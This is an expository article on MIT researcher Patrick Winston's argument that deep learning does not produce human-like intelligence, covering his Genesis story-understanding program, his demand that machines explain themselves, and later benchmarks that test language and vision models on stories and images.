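# Patrick Winston's argument that deep learning does not yield human-like intelligence

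## Patrick Winston and his claims about deep learning

Patrick Henry Winston (1943–2019) was an American computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who directed its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from 1972 to 1997. During the 2010s, the last decade of his life, deep learning became the dominant method in artificial intelligence (AI). Winston taught the method and admired its results, but he argued that it explained little about what sets human intelligence apart from that of other animals. He thought the difference was that humans tell and understand stories, and he spent his later years on Genesis, a program meant to show how they do this.

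In *Professor Patrick Winston, former director of MIT’s Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, dies*, Conner-Simons and Gordon (2019) call Winston an "MIT-lifer". He arrived as an undergraduate in 1961, earned three degrees there and joined the faculty in 1970. He chose his field after a lecture by Marvin Minsky, the founder of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. According to MIT Technology Review's *Patrick Winston ’65, SM ’67, PhD ’70* (2019), Winston had no firm plans at the time and his father was talking about law school, but he left the lecture telling his friends that he wanted to do what Minsky did.

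Minsky supervised Winston's 1970 doctoral thesis, on a program that learned structural descriptions of things built from children's blocks. To teach it "arch", Winston showed it a short series of carefully chosen examples. One arch had a wedge on top instead of a flat block, and from it the program inferred that the top piece can vary. Other examples were almost arches. In one, the two uprights touched, so the program added to its description that they must stand apart. Minsky commented that this takes a good teacher, but that the machine can learn very fast.

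### Symbols, neural networks and language models

The arch program is an example of symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit descriptions and rules that a program manipulates. Its descriptions use named relations such as "supports" and "touches". A person can read the finished description, see why the program rejects a pile of blocks, and correct a mistake by hand.

A deep neural network is a program made of many layers of simple units, and it holds no such readable description. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, using examples, until the outputs are right. Winston explained the idea to his students starting from a single unit. The unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection) and adds up the products. If the sum is large, the unit outputs a number near 1, and if it is small, a number near 0. A whole network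 is one big function, which might take in the brightness of each point in a picture and output a score for each possible label. Winston called it a "function approximator" because training can only change the weights to bring the outputs closer to the ones the trainer wants.

His smallest example had two units in a row. An input x, times a weight w₁, enters the first unit, which puts out y. Then y, times a weight w₂, enters the second unit, which puts out z. Each unit applies the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) to its weighted input a, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If d is the output the trainer wants, Winston measured performance as P = −½(d − z)², which is zero at best and otherwise negative. Calculus gives the effect on P of a small change in each weight:

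∂P/∂w₂ = (d − z) · z(1 − z) · y

∂P/∂w₁ = (d − z) · z(1 − z) · w₂ · y(1 − y) · x

The training procedure repeatedly moves both weights a small step in the direction that raises P. Both formulas start with the same factors, so the computer calculates those once, at the output end, and reuses them as it works back toward the input. Engineers call this backpropagation. Because of this reuse, the work grows only in proportion to the number of layers, although the number of paths through the network grows exponentially. In class, Winston trained a tiny network of this sort only to copy its input. It needed 694 rounds on the first try and 823 on the next, from different random starting weights.

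The procedure contains nothing specific to arches, cats or ships. Whatever a network learns about ships is spread across its weights, and this is the starting point for Winston's doubts about understanding and explanation.

A large language model is a deep neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. The computer picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. In his second lecture on neural networks, Winston taught the corresponding step for pictures, in which the program divides each output by the sum of all the outputs to turn the scores for 1,000 picture categories into probabilities. Language models finish with a very similar step over pieces of words.

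### The topic that MIT almost dropped

Both lectures belong to 6.034, MIT's undergraduate AI course, which Winston taught for many years. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Instructor Insights* lists about 300 students for the fall of 2015. MIT publishes the recordings with the Fall 2010 version of the course, but they date from the fall of 2015 and replaced the older material on neural nets, according to CosmoLearning, a catalogue of online lectures.

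Winston opened by admitting that the course staff nearly dropped neural nets in 2010, during their yearly discussion about what to cut. Many of them felt that the models of the day did not accurately represent what goes on in the brain, and, in Winston's words, nobody had ever made a neural net that was "worth a darn for doing anything". They kept the topic because students who had never heard of neural nets would invent them for themselves and waste a lot of time.

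Two years later Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his students entered a network with 60 million adjustable parameters in a contest to choose which of 1,000 categories best fitted each photograph. The network's first choice was wrong about 37% of the time, and the right answer was missing from its top five about 15% of the time. No other entry came close to this accuracy. Many of the pictures were ambiguous even to people. The network was trained on about a million pictures, roughly 1,000 for each category, whereas the arch program had needed a handful of examples.

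Winston acknowledged that the staff had been wrong about usefulness, but he did not change his mind about the brain. In the same lecture he listed things real neurons do that the standard model leaves out, such as going quiet for a while after firing and sending a pulse down only one branch of a forked fibre. He thought it "far from clear" that the model had captured what makes human thinking possible.

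### What he said, and when

Some of Winston's best-known remarks about artificial intelligence predate deep learning's success. In *Representations*, a lecture from the fall of 2010, he allowed the statistical learning programs of that time "an intelligence of sorts". The following year, after IBM's Watson had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, MIT News paraphrased Winston as saying that Watson had superb computing power but that its blunders showed it lacked human-like intelligence. The article also quotes him on how programs like Genesis might help people understand other cultures, though he predicted that such programs "won't be as smart as people for a very, very long time".

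In *The Right Way*, Winston (2012) reviewed the main approaches to AI since 1950, naming Alan Turing's idea that intelligence is a matter of complex symbolic reasoning, Minsky's many ways of thinking, robots built up from insect-level skills, statistical methods and "neural mimicry". He wrote that each had contributed something, especially to engineering, but that none had yet shown "light at the end of the tunnel". This verdict included the symbolic tradition in which he had grown up. He published it in July 2012, before Hinton's result, and his example of neural work was a book from 1986. People who quote the 2012 verdict as a dismissal of deep learning therefore read too much into it.

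Winston's views on deep learning itself date from 2015. On 28 August, in *Story Understanding*, a talk to a summer course, he discussed a program that writes captions for photographs. He called it a great engineering achievement and "not as smart as it looks". He ended by asking that any system people depend on be able to explain itself. That autumn he told the 6.034 class that image classifiers are "an engineering marvel" but "they don't see like we see".

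The journalist M. R. O'Connor interviewed Winston in the spring of 2017 for a book about navigation, part of which became the Nautilus article *The Storytelling Computer* (2019). He told her that Turing and Minsky "were wrong" because they took reasoning to be the key to intelligence, when it is a by-product of making stories. He described his own work as "screwball AI". O'Connor does not quote him on neural networks, so the interviews are evidence of his view of stories and little else.

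Winston gave the fullest statement of his position near the end of his life, in *The Genesis Enterprise* (Winston and Holmes, 2018), dated 15 December 2018. He and Dylan Holmes, a former head teaching assistant in 6.034, set out the whole research programme there. They wrote that the statistical methods then dominant in AI show perceptual intelligence, often impressively, but explain little about what is uniquely human. They called their position controversial and out of the mainstream. "I belong to the lunatic fringe that still works on symbolic reasoning," Winston said in an interview with MIT Technology Review that same month.

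### The four claims

His argument comes down to four claims:

1. The ability to tell, understand and recombine stories is the basis of human intelligence.
2. A program that recognizes something and labels it correctly does not thereby understand it.
3. Machines on which people depend must be able to explain themselves.
4. No neural network will have humanlike intelligence without the equivalent of a symbolic layer.

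Winston's symbolic layer, which he and Holmes call a "symbolic abstraction layer", is a level of a system that works with symbols and does not depend on how the level below implements them. At that level, a mind or a machine can put one description inside another. In their example, a hawk is hunting above a field when a squirrel appears. A person can record that John thinks the hawk will try to catch the squirrel, which puts a description of an event inside a description of a belief.

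These claims need different evidence, and any one of them could be false even if the others were true. The claim about stories concerns people and other primates, so no computer program can settle it alone. The demand for explanation is a rule for engineers, and whether it is sensible doesn't depend on how well neural networks perform. The claim about symbols is the broadest, since it covers every neural network that anyone might build. A network that handled stories as well as people do, without anything equivalent to a symbolic layer, would refute that claim but would not affect the claim about human stories.

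### What he granted

Winston conceded that a machine can have some kind of intelligence. When asked in August 2015 whether Watson was intelligent, he said "sure", because he thought it had a kind of intelligence, though not every kind. He saw no point in arguing over the word, and he agreed with Minsky that "intelligence" is a suitcase word, one so large that anything will fit inside. Winston and Holmes likewise did not claim that human intelligence is the only kind, and they credited crows and chimpanzees with kinds of their own. Winston's claims were about human-like intelligence, so an impressive feat by a machine does not count against them merely because it shows intelligence of some kind.

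Winston thought that machines could eventually have human-like intelligence. A slide from the August talk, *The Story Understanding Story* (2015), reads, "There is no reason to doubt that computers will think someday". He remembered the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus arguing that it could not be done, and was amused that public opinion had since swung from "impossible" to Elon Musk's warning that AI researchers were summoning a demon.

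Winston took the success of deep networks seriously and tried to explain it. In class, he trained a five-layer network, with nine or ten units in each layer, to tell a cheetah, a zebra and a giraffe apart by the height of their shadows. Training took about 160,000 rounds. He then removed units from every layer, retraining after each removal, and the network still gave the right answers with only two units per layer. But when he started a fresh network with two units per layer, it got stuck at a local maximum, a setting of the weights from which every small change makes performance worse even though a better setting exists elsewhere. His explanation was that extra units in each layer provide ways out of local maxima. But he told the students that no one quite knew why the big networks worked as well as they did.

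The last concession matters most for what came afterwards. Winston never held that a mind could not be built from neurons, real or artificial. He and Holmes pointed out that human heads are "stuffed with neurons", and they invited neural-net researchers to reproduce the abilities behind story understanding in biologically plausible networks. They resisted the idea that the best way to achieve story understanding was through hugely deep networks with billions of parameters and extremely large sets of examples, which is close to a description of large language models.

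Two months after their report, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It could continue a prompt for several paragraphs in fluent English, answer some questions about a passage and produce rough summaries. It also repeated and contradicted itself, and its longer pieces lost coherence. Winston died on 19 July of that year, aged 76. GPT-3 followed in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022, so anyone who applies his argument to models of that strength is extending it to systems he never saw.

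## Story understanding: the Genesis program and language models

Winston's claim about stories is the last step in an argument that begins with merge, the linguist Noam Chomsky's term for combining two expressions into a larger one without changing either. People can merge the result with another expression, and so on without limit. Chomsky and Robert Berwick, a computational linguist, argue that only humans can do this. Winston and Holmes inferred that merge gives humans an inner language, distinct from any spoken language, for building nested descriptions. Once people could describe events in this inner language, they could link the descriptions by cause, purpose and time. Winston and Holmes call such a linked set a story. People then began telling each other their stories, learning from them, using old ones as precedents and combining pieces of them to solve new problems.

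Winston called story understanding the foundation of all human thinking, a claim he named the Strong Story Hypothesis in a 2011 paper, *The Strong Story Hypothesis and the Directed Perception Hypothesis*. Roger Schank, who built some of the first story-reading programs in the 1970s, had already treated stories as important, but Winston's claim went further.

Most researchers treated a story as a hard problem to attack with reasoning and planning. Winston put story understanding first, which is why he thought Turing and Minsky were wrong. In an August 2015 talk, he said that Turing, as a mathematician, considered reasoning the highest human ability, and that AI researchers followed him for 20 or 30 years. Winston thought they should have asked what makes humans different from Neanderthals and chimpanzees.

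### The evidence for each step

Winston relied on the paleoanthropologist Ian Tattersall for the origin of the inner language. On Tattersall's account, people with roughly modern bodies lived for perhaps 100,000 years making simple stone tools and using fire. Then, some 50,000 to 70,000 years ago, they began to think symbolically rather suddenly, probably in a small population in southern Africa. The evidence is drilled seashells from Blombos Cave and, later, the paintings at Lascaux. Winston called such ideas "speculations" in *The Right Way*, which seems fair, because a drilled shell is good evidence that somebody wanted an ornament but much weaker evidence of a mental operation that combines expressions without limit.

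The evidence for the comparison with living apes is stronger. Winston and Holmes cite Charles Yang's study comparing young children's speech with the signing of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee exposed to American Sign Language. Yang found that the children combined words freely in new ways, but found no evidence that Nim did. However, Winston and Holmes's claim is about descriptions inside a chimpanzee's head, while Yang studied the signs a chimpanzee produced.

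Winston's favourite evidence was a set of experiments that he associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, although other researchers did the work on rats. An experimenter hides food in one corner of a rectangular room while a rat watches, then spins the rat until it loses its bearings. Two opposite corners now look the same, so the rat tries both. Small children and adults do the same. The experimenter then paints one wall blue, which distinguishes the two corners. Rats and small children still try both, but adults go to the right one. Children start to succeed when they begin using the words "left" and "right" in their own descriptions. Adults who have to repeat a text aloud as they hear it do no better than the rats. They report that they saw the blue wall but couldn't use it.

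According to Winston, Spelke's explanation is that the repeated words jam the language processor, which people need to combine different kinds of information. Winston said he interpreted the result differently, but he still counted it among the influences on his hypothesis.

The inner language is supposed to be distinct from English, so it is not obvious why repeating English should block it. Winston and Holmes also mention people who can no longer process language but still play chess, and they conjecture that the inner language survives in these patients. If it can survive the loss of English, it should survive a few minutes of repeating English. Perhaps the repetition uses up attention, but in that case the experiment shows little about language.

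Winston relied mostly on everyday observation to extend his argument from stories to education and problem solving. Children hear fairy tales, and students of law, medicine and business study cases. Winston said that even an engineer explaining a circuit tells the story of a signal passing through it. To show that problem solving could work this way, he and his students wrote a program whose knowledge consists of tiny stories in English. When asked to mix a martini, it finds a story with steps such as "Pour gin into glass", then a story about how to pour, and continues until it reaches actions it can perform directly. The program shows that a computer can solve problems by following recipes, but not that people solve them this way.

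Winston and Holmes also define "story" broadly. They require no plot, no point, and no beginning, middle or end, so a recipe counts as a story. Under this definition, the hypothesis comes close to saying that human thought uses descriptions linked by cause and purpose. Many people who put reasoning first could agree with that, and it is unclear how much Winston and Holmes would still disagree with Turing.

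### How Genesis reads *Macbeth*

Winston thought he did not understand an ability until he could build something that had it. Genesis was his attempt to build a program that understood stories, and its standard example was a summary of *Macbeth*. The 2012 version of the summary is one paragraph of plain sentences, such as "Duncan, who is Macduff's friend, is the king" and "Macbeth murders Duncan".

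A parser called START, which Boris Katz and his students developed over 25 years, turns each sentence into a small network of relations. Genesis translates these networks into its own inner language and looks up the nouns in WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a hawk is a kind of bird. Then it applies common-sense rules, which its builders also wrote in English.

The simplest rules always hold. "If X kills Y, then Y becomes dead" lets Genesis infer that Duncan is dead, which the summary never states. Other rules contain the word "may", such as "If X angers Y, Y may kill X". People do not usually kill those who anger them, so Genesis uses a "may" rule only when the killing is already in the story and nothing else explains it. A third type of rule contains "cannot" and blocks bad inferences. Killing harms the victim and harm makes people unhappy, so Genesis would infer that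 a murder victim becomes unhappy if it had no rule that a dead person cannot become unhappy.

The result is an elaboration graph, a network of the story's stated and inferred events joined by causal links. One path through it runs as follows:

Macbeth murders Duncan → Macbeth harms Duncan → Macbeth harms Macduff → Macbeth angers Macduff → Macduff kills Macbeth → Macduff harms Macbeth

The summary states only the two killings. The second "harms" follows from a rule that whoever harms a person also harms that person's friends. The "may" rule supplies the link from anger to killing, because the summary does not explain why Macduff kills Macbeth.

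Genesis then searches the graph for concept patterns, which are descriptions of themes. The pattern for revenge is "X's harming Y leads to Y's harming X", with any number of events in between. The path above fits, so Genesis reports revenge, though the text contains neither that word nor a synonym. It finds a Pyrrhic victory in the same way. Macbeth wants to be king, murders Duncan, becomes king and is happy, but the murder also leads to his own death.

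A different rule can change the interpretation. Winston ran two copies of Genesis side by side and called them Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde. Mr. Hyde had the rule about anger and interpreted Macduff's act as revenge. Dr. Jekyll had a rule linking killing to insanity and interpreted the act as insane violence. The graph shows which rule led to each interpretation.

In 2012 the summary contained 33 explicit statements, to which Genesis added 16 inferences. A longer telling in the 2018 report has 88 explicit elements, 36 deductions and 4 explanations (causal links between events already present). Winston liked to say that readers half hallucinate a story, since authors tell them just enough to keep them on track. The counts only loosely support this. Inferred elements make up about a third of the graph in 2012, 47% in a version shown in Winston's *The Genesis Story Understanding and Story Telling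 System* (2014), and 29% in 2018. For *Hansel and Gretel* the share is 12%. Winston and Holmes acknowledge that the proportion depends on how the experimenter chooses to tell the story.

### What Genesis could not do

By 2018 Winston and Holmes had prepared about 1,000 stories for Genesis. Most were only a few sentences long, and the longer ones had around 100 sentences. The team had to rewrite all of them because Genesis could not read stories that people had written for other people, so Winston and Holmes called their results "illustrations, not demonstrations".

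A good part of the understanding takes place before Genesis starts, because whoever summarizes *Macbeth* has already decided which events matter. Later versions of the summary also state some of the causes, with sentences such as "Macbeth's murdering Duncan leads to Macduff's fleeing to England".

The team also wrote Genesis's knowledge by hand, as about 100 common-sense rules and a few dozen concept patterns. They usually added these after a particular story had exposed a gap. Genesis did not detect revenge in *Macbeth* until they added the rule that anger may lead to killing. Critics complained that the program should learn such things. Winston and Holmes had mixed feelings about this, because people also learn much of what they know by being told.

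They did try a larger source, ConceptNet, which is a public collection of common-sense statements. Zhutian Yang, who worked with Winston, examined roughly 100 of its items about killing and could turn about half into usable rules. Adding these rules changed nothing important. In a crime story modelled on *Macbeth*, each killing gained four new elements, mostly restatements of what Genesis already had, and Genesis used none of the new explanation rules. ConceptNet also listed 43 causes of anger, including fishing, but had no equivalent of a rule that Genesis used all the time, that harming people angers them.

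Winston and Holmes also offered no statistical evaluation. They said public test sets should wait until other systems showed a similar range of abilities built on a common base. Large language models now use one network to answer questions about stories, summarize them, compare them and write new ones, and they read the stories in their original wording.

### Language models and whole books

*Macbeth* would be a poor test for a language model, because its training text includes the play and many essays about it. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues avoided this problem in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) by using 67 books, 63 of them novels published in 2023 or 2024. People who had read the books wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each pair containing one true and one false claim about the same event or character. The model received the whole book, on average about 98,500 words, and judged one claim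 at a time. It got credit for a pair only if it judged both claims correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 55.8%. Human readers agreed with the answer key on 148 of 152 claims, or 97.4%. The human score is for single claims and the model's is for pairs, which slightly favors the humans, but this difference is far too small to explain the gap. The models averaged 59.8% when one or two sentences were enough to determine the answer and 41.6% when it depended on the whole book. Even when they labelled a claim correctly, their explanations were often wrong.

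Scores on at least some tests rose quickly after that. The research group Epoch AI describes Fiction.liveBench as a set of 36 questions about 30 stories from a writers' website. A model has to follow the order of events, infer what the text leaves unsaid and work out what the characters are thinking. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near perfect performance on long context benchmark* reports that o3 answered every question correctly on texts of about 96,000 words, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 90.6%. However, the test is so small that a model that gets 8% of such questions wrong would still have about a one in 20 chance of a perfect score.

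Finding a plot hole is closer to what Genesis did, since it depends on how events fit together. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) used a language model to plant contradictions in old fairy tales, myths and other short stories. The model picked a fact from the first part of a story, rewrote the story as though that fact were false, and joined the original beginning to the rest of the altered version. At least three people then checked each result. The final set had 414 stories, averaging 731 words, and half of them were flawed.

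Nine undergraduates studying English judged a sample of 50 stories and were right 76% of the time. On the full set, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored 76% and OpenAI's o1 scored about 70%, where chance was 50%. A simpler program that checked pairs of sentences for contradictions scored 53%, which suggests that the task requires understanding the whole story. On stories averaging 2,700 words, the best model scored 61%.

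Models also had trouble telling stories. When Ahuja and colleagues asked several models to retell fairy tales in a modern setting, their automatic checker flagged at least 27% of the retellings, compared with 14% of the originals. These percentages are rough because the checker was a language model that made many mistakes. In one summary, a dragon begins a year-long sleep and then chases the prince, because the model left out the part where his brothers wake him.

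Later tests used harder questions about books. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could judge if an invented backstory for a character was consistent with the novel. The best system was more than 15% behind human readers, and more than 30% behind when its reasoning also had to be right. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) tested whether seven leading models could report a novel's plot, the layout of its world and how much time passes in it. None was reliable beyond 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about half the length at which o3 had its perfect score. So a model can answer particular questions about a long story and still lose track of the whole.

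All these models are older than the best ones of late 2026, so their failures may not last, and their successes are more informative. By 2025 neural networks were reading unadapted stories hundreds of times longer than anything Genesis could handle, and on short stories the best model matched English students at finding plot holes. Winston and Holmes had written that reading stories meant for people would be a "demonstration of a high order".

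### Understanding stories and explaining how people do it

Whether these results count against Winston depends on what "understanding" means. In *The Right Way*, he asked that question and answered it with examples of what everyone can say after reading *Macbeth*, such as who ends up dead, why Macduff killed Macbeth and whether the story involves revenge. By this standard, a language model understands a new story at least to the extent that it answers such questions correctly.

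The results also weaken one of his arguments about common sense. Winston thought it was unwise to rely on the Web for common sense, because people know a great deal that nobody has told them or written down. He recalled a friend warning him never to wear gloves when using a table saw. He was puzzled for a moment, then imagined a glove catching in the blade and needed no further explanation. He may well have been right about how people come to know such things, but language models get most of their common sense from writing, which evidently contains more of it than he expected. ConceptNet had no rule that harm causes anger, presumably because it was too obvious for anyone to add. A network can learn it from thousands of stories in which somebody is harmed and gets angry.

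Winston's stated aim, though, was "to understand human understanding", and he dismissed in advance systems that seemed to understand because they had processed huge numbers of stories. He and Holmes held that a model of human intelligence should do what people do and should not do what people can't. Language models fail the second requirement. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) argues that they need to become less capable to serve as models of how people predict words. It cites a finding that a language model's predictions match human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, a tiny fraction of what large models receive.

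The plot-hole study suggests the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the students scored equally but made different mistakes. The students mostly overlooked details, while the models mistook a character's bluff for a contradiction, miscounted who was still alive, or treated magic in a fairy tale as a logical error. Researchers who compare models with readers have become careful not to equate the two. *LitArc-Bench* (2026), whose design "does not assume that a model is a reader", compares a model's account of a story's emotional course with individual readers' reports at seven points in the text.

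Genesis does not pass Winston's test either. Its builders added rules until it drew the conclusions they would have drawn, and they published no comparison of its inferences with those of readers on stories new to the program. When it failed to do something people can do, Winston and Holmes attributed the failure to unfinished work, which makes the theory hard to refute. The theory's advantage is that it proposes definite steps that psychologists could look for in people. For example, they could measure whether readers link Macduff's anger to the killing while they read or only when asked why he did it.

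The Strong Story Hypothesis remains open, since no program can settle a claim about people and other primates. Winston and Holmes instead asked brain and cognitive scientists to find out when story understanding develops in childhood and which small differences in the brain set humans apart from other species.

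## Recognizing things without being able to explain them

Winston mostly used pictures to argue that a program can label something correctly without understanding it. At the end of his second lecture on neural networks, in fall 2015, he showed his students a series of images and asked whether the networks see as people do. He had used some of the same images that August in his talk on story understanding.

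Winston had in mind convolutional networks, which examine a picture piece by piece. In his example, the picture is 256 pixels on a side, and a single unit takes in a 10-by-10 square. The program slides this unit across the picture, records its output at each position, and keeps only the largest output in each small neighbourhood. It does the same with perhaps 100 different units and passes the results to later layers, which score the possible labels. The network may or may not learn to combine these local results into the outline of a whole object.

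### The picture demonstrations

The first example was a pair of school-bus photographs that look identical to a person. The network classified one as a school bus and the other as not a school bus, both with high confidence. On his slides, Winston credited the pair to a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. He told both audiences that only a few pixels differed, but Szegedy's method changes many pixels, each too slightly to see.

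Winston then showed patterns that a network confidently labelled as school buses or baseballs, though people see no object in them. He noticed something like the texture of a baseball in one of them. He suggested that the network was adding up local evidence until it had enough to rank "school bus" above the other 999 labels.

In another test, Winston's own laboratory group split a photograph into frequency bands. The coarse bands hold broad areas of light and dark, and the fine ones hold edges and texture. The group cut a rectangle out of one band, put the picture back together and checked whether the network still gave the same label. They repeated this until no further cut would preserve the label. Winston then asked his class what the remaining images showed. The students recognized a guitar, which the group had not been able to damage much without losing the label, as well as a cello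 and a pair of wolves. But they mistook a barbell for a lamp or a toilet, and a Russian wolfhound for a giraffe.

This was a classroom demonstration, and Winston gave no counts. It also favoured the network, because his group had searched for what that particular network could do without. A search for what people can do without might well produce pictures that people recognize and the network does not. The network also had only 1,000 labels to choose from, while the students could have said anything. Even so, the pictures support his conclusion that the networks "don't see like we see", at least in the sense that the network could recognize pictures from scraps that meant little to a person.

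Winston also showed both audiences a photograph that a Google program had captioned "A group of young people playing a game of frisbee". He said a naive viewer would think the program knew what it is to play or to be young. In August, he had pointed out that the program had learned nothing about motion because it was trained on still photographs. He guessed that it would write the same caption if someone replaced the young faces with old ones. He called this "parasitic semantics" because the reader, not the program, supplies the caption's meaning. Google's researchers had also published some of the program's failures, including a caption that wrongly described a cat as lying down.

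Follow-up tests would check Winston's claim better than a single caption can, since a correct caption looks the same whatever produced it. Someone could swap the faces, as he suggested, or ask what will happen if a player misses the catch. The more of these tests a program passes, the less of the understanding has to come from the reader.

The same charge applies to Genesis. When the program reports revenge in *Macbeth*, only the reader knows what it is like to want revenge. Winston and Holmes accepted that the symbols in any story-understanding system without senses or limbs remain "ungrounded in our physical world". They were working on a robot that could tell the story of what it saw and did.

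### Texture, shape and newer models

Three years later, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the idea about texture. They made pictures that combined one thing's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for three tenths of a second and chose one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, did so 22.1% of the time, and Hinton's 2012 network did so 42.9% of the time.

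Networks rely on texture partly because it is often enough to identify an object. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that could process only patches 9 pixels wide, and its top five labels included the right one for 70% of ordinary photographs. This result supports Winston's guess about local appearance.

But Geirhos and colleagues then restyled over a million training photographs, each to look like a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time. The network's design had not changed, so its earlier preference for texture came largely from its training pictures. Winston was right about the networks he showed his students, but neural networks do not have to recognize images that way.

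Later researchers found faults in the test. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the misleading texture from the background, while leaving it on the object, raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures had. Some of the improvement from retraining may therefore have come from ignoring backgrounds. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples in which the supposed texture contains recognizable shapes.

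Models that take both images and text seem to favor shape over texture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), a neutral prompt often gave results similar to those from a prompt about shape, while a prompt about texture changed the answers more. According to *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), small image classifiers trained with guidance from language also relied on shape much more than ordinary ones did.

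Models' results vary widely on parts of seeing other than shape. *KidVis* (2026) gave basic visual tasks to three children aged six and seven, who scored about 95 out of 100, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 66. Newer models are considerably better. In September 2026, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* found that six leading models all did well at recognizing objects, telling similar ones apart, counting and reading text in pictures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also matched people at two-dimensional spatial reasoning.

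The widest gap is in an ability Winston thought was distinctively human. His Directed Perception Hypothesis holds that people differ from other primates partly because they can direct their own senses and imagination. In August 2015 he asked his audience how many African countries the equator crosses, then showed them a map. People who don't know the answer can run their eyes along the line and count. Winston thought the language system was giving the visual system a small program to run, and he called this "a miracle".

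*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested leading models on 17 tasks that require this kind of repeated looking, such as counting the separate connected shapes in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 problems, and it solved 2 without the pictures. Claude Fable 5 solved 3. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may be smaller now, but as of July 2026 the tested models did not look at pictures the way people do.

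### The man and the cat

In the August talk, Winston asked the audience what he was doing, and they answered that he was drinking. Then he showed them a cat drinking. He said that people use the same word for both because the story is the same, with thirst followed by some activity that brings liquid into the mouth. The two look nothing alike. He predicted that no deep neural network "trained on me" would ever recognize what the cat was doing.

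Winston's prediction is only that a network that learned about drinking solely from pictures of him would not recognize it in a cat. Current models that take images and text have little trouble with a picture like this one, but their success does not refute him, because they learned from enormous collections that contain many drinking cats.

A fair test would remove every picture and description of an animal drinking from the training material and then show the model the cat. A model that still recognized drinking would have connected the cat to a person drinking through something other than appearance, perhaps through text about thirst, water and mouths. That would count against Winston's broader view that a network can match only what looks alike. However, his audience had all seen animals drink, so the example does not show that people recognize what the cat is doing through story alone.

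### Machines that defend their decisions

Before deep learning succeeded, Winston had already complained about machines that cannot explain themselves. In 2011, after IBM's Watson had won at *Jeopardy!*, he spoke at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary. Mearian reports in *Why IBM’s Watson is not smarter than a 5th grader* that Winston said Watson couldn't attend a conference about Watson and "would have nothing to say about itself". He also called the machine a tremendous engineering achievement.

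Neural networks made the problem worse. In another of his demonstrations with the shadows of cheetahs, zebras and giraffes, Winston trained a small network only to reproduce the height of each shadow. Ten input units fed three inner units, which fed ten outputs, so the three inner units had to encode the height. One of them responded to short shadows. The other two responded to patterns that looked random, rather than to medium and tall shadows as one might expect. Winston concluded that the network had encoded a generalization in a form that people can't read.

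His demand that machines explain themselves was also his answer to public fears about AI. He thought a machine that people depend on should be able to say why it thinks it sees a school bus, and to defend itself "in something analogous to a court of law". He also suggested, half-jokingly, that engineers could run very smart machines in a realistic simulation for a long time before releasing them, to see whether they were dangerous. He added that perhaps humans are that simulation, and that if so "it's not going very well".

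By 2018 the demand for explanation had become more urgent. Winston and Holmes wrote that machines that record their own experiences as stories could explain themselves, and they called this "our only hope for safety" as people come to depend on such machines. "Only" is too strong, because engineers can also test a machine, limit what it can do, or leave the final decision to a person. An explanation prevents harm only if it is true and somebody checks it in time.

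### How Genesis explains an answer

Winston's main example was a murder story from a psychological study by Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng. Lu, a Chinese student in America, fails his dissertation defence, envies a fellow student named Shan, and shoots his advisor, Shan and himself. Morris and Peng asked American and Chinese graduate students to rate how much various factors had contributed to the shootings, with 1 meaning "not a cause". The Americans gave America's individualistic and selfish values an average rating of 1.2, and the Chinese gave them 2.5.

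Winston wanted Genesis to reproduce this difference, so he asked it whether Lu killed Shan because America is individualistic. The story doesn't mention individualism, so at first nothing in the elaboration graph connects it to the killing. Genesis then goes through these steps:

1. It looks for "America is individualistic" in the story and does not find it.
2. It checks whether the reader it is modelling believes this. The Chinese reader does, so Genesis adds the belief to the story.
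3. It applies its common-sense rules again, which may produce new events and causal links.
4. It searches for a path of causes from the belief to the killing, finds one and answers yes.

The version that models an American reader has no such belief to add, so it answers no. The 2018 report describes the same procedure with a different belief, that America glorifies violence. The path runs from that belief, through Lu studying in America and becoming vicious and then murderous, to the killing. The question increased the deductions in Genesis's graph from 8 to 11 and the explanatory links from 1 to 6.

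While it does this, Genesis records its steps as another story, including its questions, its conclusions about what it believes, and its checks. It can then read that story like any other. Winston was pleased with this and said one could call the system aware of its own behaviour, though he counted "self-awareness" among Minsky's suitcase words.

The record is a faithful explanation because it lists the steps the program actually carried out. But Winston and Holmes pointed out that Genesis cannot answer questions about how its search for a path works, which is written in ordinary code. They compared Genesis to a person who can describe drinking from a glass but, when asked how they close their fingers, can only say that they will it and it happens.

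A faithful explanation can still be a bad one. Genesis did not use America's values in its analysis until somebody asked a leading question, and its answer depends on a belief that its builders gave it. The graph in the report also shows that the rule Genesis used to infer that Lu was vicious led it to infer the same about Shan, the victim, because he too came from China to study in America. The inference about Shan is silly, but anyone who reads the graph can find it and correct the rule, which is what Winston wanted from an explanation.

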